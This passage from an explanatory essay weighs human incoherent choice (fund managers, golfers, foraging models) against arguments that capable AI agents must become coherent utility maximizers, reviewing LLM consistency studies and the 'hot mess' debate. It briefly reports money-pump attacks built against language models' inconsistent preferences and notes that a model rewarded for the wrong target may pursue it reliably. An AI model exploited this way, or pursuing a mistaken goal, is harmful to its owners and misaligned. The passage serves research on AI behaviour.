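Professional investors show a similar mixture of skill and costly habit. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2023) studied the trades of managers who invest for large clients such as pension funds. Their 2021 working paper covers 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016 in 783 portfolios, worth an average of $573 million each. The average portfolio beat its benchmark, usually a broad market index, by about 2.6 percent a year.

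Akepanidtaworn and colleagues compared each purchase with putting the same money into a random share the manager already owned, and each sale with selling another of the manager's shares at random. Over the following year, the shares that managers bought did better than the random alternative by more than 1 percent of the money invested. The shares they sold also did better than the ones they could have sold instead, by about 0.8 percent, so the managers would have done better by choosing at random which shares to sell.

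The managers were more than 50 percent more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares with middling returns. Among managers holding the same share on the same day, those for whom its return stood out from the rest of their portfolio were more likely to sell it. In interviews, many described selling mainly as a way to raise cash for the next purchase, which may explain the pattern.

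Managers sold much better on days when companies announced their earnings, beating random selling, and their purchases were no worse than usual. New information in the announcements may have made selling easier, but the pattern suggests that managers can sell well when something draws their attention to a share they already own. Unlike the golfers, they may therefore be able to correct much of the bias without doing worse elsewhere.

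### How success and costly bias coexist

The managers lose much less money through their selling than they gain through their other skills. If a manager sells about 4 percent of the portfolio each month, a loss of 0.8 percent on those sales costs about 0.4 percent of the portfolio a year. That is roughly 2.2 million dollars for the average portfolio, but much less than the 2.6 percent by which the portfolios beat their benchmarks. Ordinary households can also lose money in one area and still grow richer overall.

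A bias also has little effect on who wins if the competitors share it. In the golf data, 94 percent of players did worse on birdie putts than on similar par putts, and the size of the gap was not detectably linked to a player's world ranking. The $640,000 estimate assumes that one golfer improves while the others stay the same. If all the golfers corrected the bias, they would still be competing for the same prize money.

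Competition can remove people whose mistakes outweigh their skill, but those who remain may still make mistakes. Pope and Schweitzer included only golfers with at least 1,000 recorded putts, and clients choose fund managers partly for their past returns. Someone whose bias had ruined their results would probably not appear in either study. These experts are good evidence that people can succeed despite a bias that hurts their results, but they can't show how such a bias affects people in general.

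Neither bias is quite the kind of inconsistency the CCEI measures. The golfers respond to a label that doesn't affect their total score, and the managers take less care over one decision than over another.

### Choices that only look inconsistent

Some choices that break a consistency rule do the chooser no harm because the researcher has described the options too narrowly. Arkes and colleagues take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left and the guest politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

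A stable preference for eating fruit without being rude explains why the guest takes nothing when there is one apple but takes an apple when there are two. Taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two, so the guest faces different options in the two cases. If we ignore this difference, the choices break the rule that an extra option shouldn't reverse a choice between the others.

Redescribing the options can also explain away almost any reversal, if every choice counts as a new situation. The explanation from manners is better because it makes a testable prediction, that the guest will take the last apple when eating alone or once everyone else has had one.

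An animal looking for food can also seem to have cyclical preferences. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer in which an animal uses one unit of energy per period, can store up to 40, and starves if its reserves reach zero. It chooses between feeding places that differ in food and danger.

| Place | Chance of finding 2 units of food | Chance of being killed | Average change in reserves |
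|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This looks odd because C is as safe as B and has more food, so if B is better than A, C should be too.

The pattern makes sense if the two places on offer now will also be available later. An animal with only A and B can't rebuild its reserves quickly, so it has to start using B while its reserves are still fairly high. An animal with A and C can stay safe at A for longer, because C will refill its reserves quickly if they run low. It is choosing between going to C now and staying at A with C to fall back on. The animal always aims to survive, and its choices form a cycle only because the options are described without including what will be available later.

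### A shortcut that creates a real cycle

A person can also make truly cyclical choices because they use a shortcut that is better than a simpler, consistent one. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone choosing between cars:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car is consistent, but will give up one and a half stars of safety to save 400 dollars. Suppose the buyer instead picks the safer car whenever the price difference is below 1,000 dollars. They choose car A over car B and car B over car C, which are sensible trades. But A costs 1,200 dollars more than C, so they choose C over A, and the three choices form a cycle.

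The new rule is better than always buying the cheaper car, even though it is less consistent, but it isn't the best rule available. If the buyer valued each star at 500 dollars, they would rank A first, C second and B third, with no cycle. But they would have to decide how much safety is worth to them, which takes more thought than ignoring small price differences. The cycle may do no harm to someone who buys a car once every ten years and never meets a trader offering all three swaps.

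## What human success implies for artificial agents

People have done very well despite making inconsistent choices, that is, without acting as if they were maximizing a single utility function. Their success bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to act that way, on the grounds that choosing in any other way would leave the systems worse off.

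### The argument from avoidable losses

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. As Riley Harris summarizes it, an AI system that did anything other than maximize expected utility would accept a series of trades that guaranteed it a loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, argues that some of the effort that goes into making such systems capable should also remove wasteful habits. If an outsider can easily see that a system picks dominated options, and a better way of choosing takes little computation, strong optimization should already have found the better way. He therefore thinks people won't be able to predict a specific incoherent choice by a sufficiently advanced system, though it may still make mistakes too subtle for people to foresee.

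People look like a counterexample:

1. People's choices are measurably incoherent.
2. People are highly capable.
3. Artificial agents will work under conditions similar enough to ours.
4. So capable artificial agents need not become coherent.

Humans are capable but incoherent, and this one example is enough to refute the claim that capability requires perfect coherence. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that losses push agents towards coherence, which Grace (2021) defends in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If an agent keeps losing things it cares about, both the agent and its developers have a reason to change how it chooses. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, takes a similar view in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which describes a pressure towards coherence but no logical guarantee of goal-directed behaviour.

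### How good a counterexample people are

People are incoherent, but not wildly so. The Dutch participants were far more consistent than random choosers, and many people correct their violations of simple rules when they see them. Human success is therefore evidence that rough coherence can be enough. Greater coherence may still help, since the more consistent Dutch households tended to be wealthier, although nobody has shown that consistency was the reason.

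Human capability also depends heavily on groups, which can be incoherent even if every member is consistent. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper Harris summarizes, gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a factory. One prefers Lyon to Turin to Graz, another Turin to Graz to Lyon, and the third Graz to Lyon to Turin. By two votes to one, the board prefers Lyon to Turin, Turin to Graz, and Graz to Lyon. Many companies use majority votes despite fierce competition, so these cycles can't usually be ruinous.

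Success against rivals is weaker evidence. Professional golfers can win despite a bias that hurts their scores, partly because their competitors share it. An AI agent that competes with more coherent agents would not have that protection.

### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Some philosophers reject the original argument for reasons that don't depend on evidence about people. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that, contrary to what many writers on AI have assumed, no theorem shows that every agent who fails to maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.

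An agent can avoid sure losses without being able to rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and adding 100 euros to either one wouldn't give it a preference. It might give up Paris with a 100-euro bonus for Rome, then give up Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up 100 euros worse off. It can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

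In the discussion of Thornley's article, a critic replies that Yudkowsky meant something looser, that agents who avoid a particular kind of self-inflicted loss are coherent in a corresponding way. The reply is fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that avoiding money pumps gives an agent a reason to remove cycles from its preferences but not necessarily to fill every gap in them.

Bales also doubts that AI systems will become impossible to exploit. In real life, most exploitation works through lies, better information or greater power, and a perfectly coherent agent is still vulnerable to all of these. Coherence can also take an impossible amount of computing, because the agent has to work out the best choice across every detailed possibility. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else. Bales allows that there may be some pressure towards coherence,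 especially where exploitation is likely. That seems the most defensible version of the claim, and human success doesn't contradict it.

### When small losses compound

The strength of the pressure depends on how much each mistake costs and whether the losses compound. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 percent of its wealth at each decision. After n decisions, it has 0.995ⁿ of its starting wealth left. The table compares this agent with one that stakes a fixed 0.1 percent of its starting wealth each time and loses 0.5 percent of that stake.

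| Decisions | Left if everything is at stake | Left if a small fixed sum is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.5% |

Losses compound only if whatever remains after one decision is at stake in the next. This is true of a trading program that reinvests its whole fund, but not of a program that orders groceries, because a bad purchase on Monday doesn't put more of the household's money at risk on Tuesday. Losses also stop compounding if the agent detects and corrects its mistake. An agent that does so after ten decisions loses about 5 percent, even with everything at stake.

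An agent can also grow richer while its losses compound. If each decision would otherwise earn 1 percent, an agent that loses 0.5 percent of its wealth each time would have about 140 times its starting wealth after 1,000 decisions, compared with about 21,000 times without the losses. Human success therefore shows that an incoherent agent can prosper, but not that it could keep up with a coherent one.

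Mistakes can build up in work as well as in money. If an agent makes a wrong assumption early in a long coding task, all the code it writes afterwards may depend on that assumption. Tests that catch the error early limit the damage, much as checking the accounts limits a trader's losses.

### How artificial agents differ from people

The weakest premise is that artificial agents will face conditions like ours. A person who makes one important financial decision a month needs 83 years to make 1,000 of them, while a program that makes one a second needs 17 minutes. A loss per decision that is too small to matter in a human life could therefore ruin the program's owner before anyone notices.

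Copies of one AI system can also all make the same mistake. If 10,000 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of falling for a misleading offer, about 100 of them will. If 10,000 identical copies of a system respond alike, one offer in 100 may fool all of them and the rest may fool none. The average loss is the same, but the worst losses are far larger, and a swindler can test offers on one copy until one works. But a developer who finds the flaw can correct every copy at once.

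Deliberate adversaries matter more for the same reason. Psychologists who searched for money pumps against people found no real case, but researchers have already built them against language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes how Chadwick and colleagues used models' cyclical preferences to construct trades that drain value from the models, and the models' contradictory probabilities to construct bets they were certain to lose. This shows that such attacks are possible, not that they are common. But people who lost money to similar trades in experiments soon stopped accepting them. An AI agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't learn that way, so the same trades may work on it again the next day.

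Training can remove costly errors more thoroughly than experience does in people. Andrews proposes giving models made-up budget problems and penalizing them by the amount their CCEI falls below 1. The penalty depends only on how consistent a model's choices are with one another, so no one has to know the right answers.

Training may also make models more consistent when developers aren't aiming for it. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real events well. Its forecasts also contradicted each other less, although the training didn't target contradictions. This is direct evidence for the pressure Grace describes, at least for beliefs. But training corrects only mistakes that affect the reward. British cardholders kept repaying the wrong card because their statements never showed what it cost them, and a model could likewise keep a bad habit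 that doesn't lower its reward.

Laws and habits protect people from many of their own mistakes. Customers can cancel some purchases, bankrupt people can start again, and cautious buyers wait before making a big decision. Developers could give AI agents similar protection, such as spending limits, waiting periods or a person who approves large payments. Their design choices therefore partly determine how closely an agent's situation resembles a human one. Good safeguards would also weaken the pressure on agents to become coherent, because an agent that can't lose much has less to gain from correcting itself.

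### Language models take the budget test

Researchers can also test AI systems directly, with the same tasks they give people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, 25 budget choices in each of four settings: risky assets, payments now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each set of choices 100 times and also tested 347 Americans.

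The table shows the average CCEI. The first two columns cover the standard version of the task, and the other two cover versions in which the researchers changed how they presented the choices to the model.

| Setting | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choice of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
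| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, the model was more consistent than people. Its scores fell sharply when the prices were reworded, for example from "1 point = 2 units" to "0.5 points = 1 unit", which leaves the budget unchanged. In the sharing task, it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. People also became less consistent with the new presentations, but their drop was smaller.

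Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar. Whatever the reason, its near-perfect score depended partly on the wording. The result is also dated, since GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

Later budget tests don't fill the gap. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that telling models to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made them violate GARP more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that nobody had run GARP tests on models trained with some newer methods for learning from human preferences.

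### Do better models have more coherent preferences?

In most newer tests, models choose between described outcomes instead of baskets of goods. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave models many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for their choices. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent values, as the argument from avoidable losses would predict.

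Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested that conclusion more strictly. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that picks an outcome over an alternative should still pick it when the outcome is made better. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often the model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

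Across 16 model set-ups, this happened in only 59.5 percent of cases on average. The models chose the better version 97.3 percent of the time when they compared two versions directly, but their choices did not reliably reflect that ranking when they compared the versions with something else.

The test is harsh on small drops, so a model fails if it picks an outcome 10 times out of 20 and a slightly better version 9 times. It is lenient on models that reject all seven versions every time, which pass because their preference never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored highest, at 80.1 percent, but its answers changed relatively little from one version to the next, so its score may partly reflect a weak response to the improvements.

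Letting a model reason before answering made a large difference for the three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning doesn't always help. The score of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues also conclude that coherence doesn't increase with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the largest GPT-5.4 model. This is weak evidence against *Utility Engineering*, because it comes mainly from three related models and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

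In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues tested models against the axioms of expected utility theory. According to Andrews, violations were widespread but much less common in models that reasoned at length. For two of the four axioms, including independence, the researchers told the models to maximize money, so those results show how well a model can apply a goal it was given, rather than whether it has stable preferences of its own.

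### Rankings that appear only on average

In the newest of these tests, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse, such as betraying one's group or physically harming someone. Each set of questions covered every pair of seven moral principles. They used six sets of examples and presented each in two orders, which gave 12 tests per model and 60 in all.

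In 36 of the 60 tests, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the answer the model favoured for every pair. That is far more than chance would produce, since a model that favoured one side of each of the 21 pairs at random would fit a ranking only about once in 400 tests. However, only 8 tests met a stricter standard, which required the model to give at least 90 percent probability to the answer that fit the ranking.

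Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in half of its comparisons. The researchers turned reasoning off in all five models, so these results probably understate what the models can do with it on.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 tests, four of the five models seemed to have clear and nearly identical moral rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the model's answers in any single test. Averaging is a sensible way to look for a weak tendency in noisy answers, but an AI agent makes each decision from one wording and one order, so the average can make its behaviour look more coherent than it is.

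The tests show that capable models can still be quite inconsistent, but not whether the inconsistency will last. Reasoning reduces it in most of the models tested, training can reduce it further, and companies have since released stronger models.

### Consistent answers and consistent goals

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a system pursues a goal. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah makes this point about expected utility in general. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reasoning. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches.

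Budget tests are more informative than this, because researchers decide in advance what the options are and assume that more of each good is better. But researchers still learn little about goals from them. A model that always buys equal amounts of meat and tomatoes gets a CCEI of 1 but may still abandon a long task halfway through. A system could also work steadily towards one goal for days and give contradictory answers about unrelated trades. Persistence towards a goal matters more than a consistency score for predicting what an AI agent will do over a long period.

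The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has suggested that more intelligent systems may be less likely to behave as if they had a single goal. If this "hot mess" hypothesis is right, a very capable AI system that goes wrong will tend to act erratically rather than steadily pursue the wrong aim. In a survey he published in 2023, one group of people ranked animals, AI models, well-known people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings were only impressions, and a large company may look incoherent just because it does many things.

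Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on models' errors. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, but includes variance if its wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. The researchers measure incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

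The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. This held for science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. It also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain it. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger versions' errors were less random on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the random part, as expected, but an agent can't average a payment it has already sent with other attempts.

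A model can become less erratic even as randomness accounts for a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its measured incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for the small model.

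This is one reason critics disliked the word. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results. In the discussion of the first critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researchers had not measured whether a model's errors within a single attempt pointed the same way, which is closer to asking whether the model was pursuing a goal.

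The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had aimed at roughly the right target. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may learn to pursue it more reliably. The researchers expect bias to dominate in that case, so the system would fail in consistent ways.
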